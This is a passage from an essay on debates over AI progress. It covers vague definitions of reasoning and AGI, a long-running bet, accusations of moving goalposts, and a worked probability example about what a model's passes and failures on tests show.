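Vague terms made claims on both sides hard to disprove. LeCun told the Financial Times in May 2024, as PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head* reports, that language models cannot reason "in any reasonable definition of the term". That wording lets a critic dismiss any definition the models meet as unreasonable. A 2025 post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, gives a precise date, but people define AGI very differently. In February 2026 the comment in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors argued that human-level general intelligence had already arrived. Unless the two sides agree on a definition,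 both may claim in 2030 that they were right.

Even a formal bet with a clear deadline can be hard to settle. Marcus has one that runs until the end of 2027, and its conditions include books of Pulitzer quality and scientific discoveries of Nobel quality. The bettors may need a jury to decide whether any work meets those standards.

### Moving the goalposts

Situational Awareness says sceptics claim year after year that deep learning can't do something and are then "quickly proven wrong". One of Caplan's readers, commenting on GPT-4's A, made the sharper complaint that sceptics admit a model can answer one question but object that it gets a harder one wrong, ignoring that it couldn't answer the first six months earlier.

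Sceptics reply, often fairly, that the early tests were poor measures, so passing them proves little. A failure can be strong evidence that an ability is missing even if a pass is only weak evidence that it is present. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. A model with the ability passes a certain test 95% of the time, and a model without it still passes 60% of the time by some shortcut. A failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 11%, while a pass raises it only to 61%. Someone who found a failure convincing can therefore still doubt the ability after a pass without being inconsistent.

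But by the same arithmetic, the sceptic can't ignore the pass. If the model passes five independent tests of this kind, the probability rises to about 91%. It may be reasonable to call each test flawed, but a sceptic who is as confident after the fifth pass as before the first has changed the standard the model must meet. The passes count for less if developers trained the model on similar tests, which is why new exams and unsolved problems are so valuable.

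The defence also works only for people who offered a test as evidence of something else. LeCun's statement about the table was a prediction about the answer itself, so a correct answer refutes it however the model produced it. The same is true of any claim that models will "never" do a particular task.

Sceptics hold different views, so it is unfair to accuse them collectively of changing the rules. Hofstadter gave up his position when the evidence went against him. Marcus has denied for years that language models alone will lead to general intelligence, though he thinks it is achievable. He repeats both points in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025). He had not promised to change his mind if a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so he was not changing his criteria when he said that the proof did not mean general intelligence had arrived.

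The Riemann hypothesis is nevertheless an awkward case for sceptics in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, says in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that people had named it in advance more often than any other mathematical result as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. They didn't choose it in response to a failure by GPT-3, and nobody could have trained a model on the answer. Anyone who named it should now either accept it as a sign or explain why it was the wrong choice. The most plausible explanation is that Alpöge guided the work, whereas most people who named the problem presumably imagined a machine solving it alone.

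Enthusiasts also change the criteria for success, usually to make them easier to meet. Amodei's forecast about code became a statement about his own company and some of its customers. A company can also announce sooner that it has achieved general intelligence if it defines the term more loosely.
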